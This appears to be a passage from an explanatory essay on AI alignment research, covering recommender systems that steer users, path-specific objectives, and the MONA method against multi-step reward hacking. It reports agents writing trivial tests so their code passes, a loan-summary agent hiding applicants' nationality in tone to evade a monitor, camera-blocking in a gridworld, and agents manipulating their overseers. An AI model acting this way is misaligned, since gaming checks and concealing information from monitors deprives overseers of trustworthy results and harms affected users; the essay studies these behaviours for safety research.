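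The researchers also plotted how much users had changed against the recommender's accuracy. At low accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop changed their users less than ordinary ones did. They changed users more only when accuracy was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only relatively strong learners can detect the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether capability brings steering back, but it is weak evidence. Accuracy in this simulator is partly a result of drift, which makes users easier to predict, so a recommender above 60% may have got there by changing its users. The plot also averages over all trials, learners and time steps, so the high-accuracy cases may come later in training, when more drift has built up. A test of capability would compare small and large networks facing the same users, but all the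 networks here were the same size.

The recommender experiment shows that steering can arise without any model of steering. The recommender predicts what each type of user will click, which makes it a human model, but none of its training targets concern how a recommendation will change the user. The outer loop copied the recommenders whose users happened to become predictable. An auditor probing the finished network might find only a good predictor of clicks and conclude that the system uses its human model purely for inference.

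Context swapping did not noticeably reduce drift in recommenders with the outer loop, and it mostly slowed learning in those without it. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this environment because the copies diverge as their users change, so the best recommendations differ between copies.

### Changing the score that selection uses

In their work on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues ran the same simulator 100 times with different random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate, but treated users' loyalty as something the system could try to influence, since a site may reasonably earn loyalty by giving good service.

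The researchers applied their change to the outer loop. When selecting which recommenders to copy, the procedure scored them as though users' interests had followed a default course. The researchers tried all three ways of estimating that default: fixing interests at their starting values, simulating interests under random recommendations, and assuming that each user's interest in their favourite topic grew slightly at every step.

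All three reduced the drift in interests compared with ordinary selection, and accuracy stayed about the same. The simulated random policy did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed as fast as before, as the researchers intended, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping looked effective early on because it slowed learning, but later it improved accuracy and led to more drift.

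None of the methods stopped the drift. Random recommendations also cause it, because people in this simulator come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender changes users' interests faster because it repeatedly shows each user the same topic. Part of the drift is therefore a side effect of recommending accurately, which is the permitted job, and no change to the incentive will remove it.

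The simulator also gave the researchers exact figures for every user's interests and an exact rule for how those interests change, neither of which a real site would have.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

A purely short-sighted assistant may be safe but not very useful, because it never learns that asking a question now will help later. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose that an overseer supply the foresight. Farquhar was also lead author of the work on path-specific objectives, and his co-author Rohin Shah had debated human models with Garrabrant.

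At each step, the agent learns to choose the action *a* in state *s* that maximizes

r_I(*s*, *a*) + r_A(*s*, *a*),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. Training never passes reward from a later step back to an earlier one. Suppose the shopping assistant starts by asking what size of kettle the customer needs. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the question earns credit if a sale follows, for whatever reason. Under MONA, it earns credit only if the overseer judges it a sensible thing to ask.

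The researchers were concerned with *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired plan that requires at least two steps. They built three environments where such a plan exists. In each, they gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards, so the two methods differed in whether later rewards could shape earlier steps.

In the first experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes a program. One reward depends on whether the tests are correct, but not on how well they cover the problem, and another depends on how many of those tests the program passes. The ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training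 but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In the second environment, the agent summarizes a loan application, and a monitor penalizes any hint of the applicant's nationality. The agent then accepts or rejects the application based only on its own summary. The researchers created synthetic data in which the applicant's finances predict the rewarded answer 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average a reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

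The ordinary agent beat that figure while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

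The third, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera can score twice. When the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized, short horizons produced the intended behaviour and longer ones produced more camera-blocking. In a further test, MONA trained the habit out of an agent that began by always blocking the camera. The approval in this test was based on the value of each position to an agent that behaves as intended, so blocking the camera wasted time. A path-specific objective does not guarantee that old habits will be removed, because it can be indifferent to them.

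### What MONA costs

MONA does not optimize total reward, so its measured performance will nearly always be lower than that of an agent that does. It also misses good strategies that the overseer cannot recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts, so an overseer would not have approved it in advance, but it turned out to be brilliant.

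The performance loss depends on the overseer. If approval equals the true value of each position under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the value under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as that expert. When the researchers added noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon still gave strong performance with no camera-blocking.

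"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" does not recommend its method for current systems. It argues that developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking, and that the method will matter once systems learn strategies people cannot evaluate.

### The judge as the target

MONA removes the incentive to prepare a hack for later, but Farquhar and colleagues state that a MONA agent, like any agent that maximizes approval, still has an incentive to manipulate whoever approves its actions. They also say that MONA cannot fix flattery, since a flattering reply earns its reward in a single step. Ratings of single chatbot replies already work much like MONA's approvals, and Williams and colleagues found substantial exploitation in conversations of one or two turns.

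The method moves the problem of keeping interpreting people separate from steering them to the overseer. The overseer's forecasts become part of the reward, so training favours whatever the agent can learn about how the overseer forecasts, including the overseer's mistakes. The loan experiments suggest that an agent could learn this easily. Early in training, the ordinary agent's slanted summaries also worked on an untrained copy of the model making the decision. The agent had found wording that swayed a reader, in this case a language model rather than a person, without being given a model of that reader.

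Basing approval on results is meant to avoid the overseer's mistakes, but it can reward an agent for influencing whoever produces those results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task by giving each summary to a frozen model, letting it decide, and using the outcome as the approval. The agent quickly learned to put nationality back into the tone of its summaries, because the frozen model responded to it. An overseer who finished the task personally and reported how it went could be influenced in the same way.

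They rank several ways of producing approval by how much it depends on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task, which limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. A prediction market would allow cleverer plans, but traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly forecast a high reward and push the approval up without telling anyone why. At the far end, an overseer who watches the whole episode and adds up the actual rewards recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Basing approval on results instead of a person's opinion therefore avoids relying on a judgment the agent may learn to sway, but it can bring back the multi-step hacks.

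### A small extension

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), the independent researcher Heath tested what happens when a learned judge replaces the ideal one. In the original team's released data, the ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and the MONA agent in none. These figures are therefore not an independent replication.

Heath's new experiments replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting whether an action leads to the intended behaviour and the other whether it leads to camera-blocking. The reward was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval.

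That result is only weak evidence about safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original work, and most settings were run only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or one that blocks the camera. The pilot does show that the good results in the original grid experiments depended heavily on a judge that already had the right answer.

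### Outer loops in ordinary development

Most developers choose among versions of a system by comparing scores, though few would describe their work as population-based training. In hyperparameter search, they train a model with many different settings and keep the best version. In model selection, they choose which finished version to release.

Krueger and colleagues give two reasons why population-based training is stronger than most methods of this kind. It copies weights, so it can directly select those that cause a shift in the data, whereas a search over settings affects the weights only indirectly. It also selects many times in one training run. In the recommender experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, it selected 200 times, once every ten steps. A shop that picked the best version of its assistant once a month would need almost 17 years to make as many selections. But if it built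 each new version from the weights of the last winner, it would be running a slow version of the same procedure.

How developers compare versions probably matters more than how often they do it. If they score every version on the same past conversations, the incentive to change customers stays hidden, because the customers in those records cannot change. Giving each version its own group of live customers can reveal the incentive, because no other version then shares the gain from changing them.

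The length of the trial determines how much selection can reward steering. Suppose one version of the assistant draws out its conversations. It sells 2% less than its rival in the first week, because customers find it tedious, and 1% more in every later week, because they are worn down. The shop would reject it after a one-week trial, but after four weeks it is ahead by 1% of a week's sales, so the shop keeps it. Long trials are otherwise good practice because they catch damage that short ones miss, such as customers slowly leaving.

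The shop could instead reassign customers to versions at random every day, which amounts to context swapping. If a version tired its customers on Monday, those customers would be spread across all the versions on Tuesday. But the shop could then no longer tell which version was driving customers away.

The same pressure could undo MONA, because developers can tune the number of steps over which an agent optimizes. In Camera Dropbox, blocking the camera earns roughly twice the measured reward of the intended behaviour, so a developer who tuned this horizon for measured reward would lengthen it until the agent learned to block the camera.

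OpenAI's user trial of the flattering GPT-4o update was a selection step of this sort, but it involved only one decision, not hundreds. Krueger and colleagues ran their outer loops on simulated users and on networks far smaller than a chat model. Farquhar and colleagues used a real language model in two of their MONA environments but did not study an outer loop. None of these experiments combined a capable model, real customers and repeated selection on how those customers respond, as a large company would.
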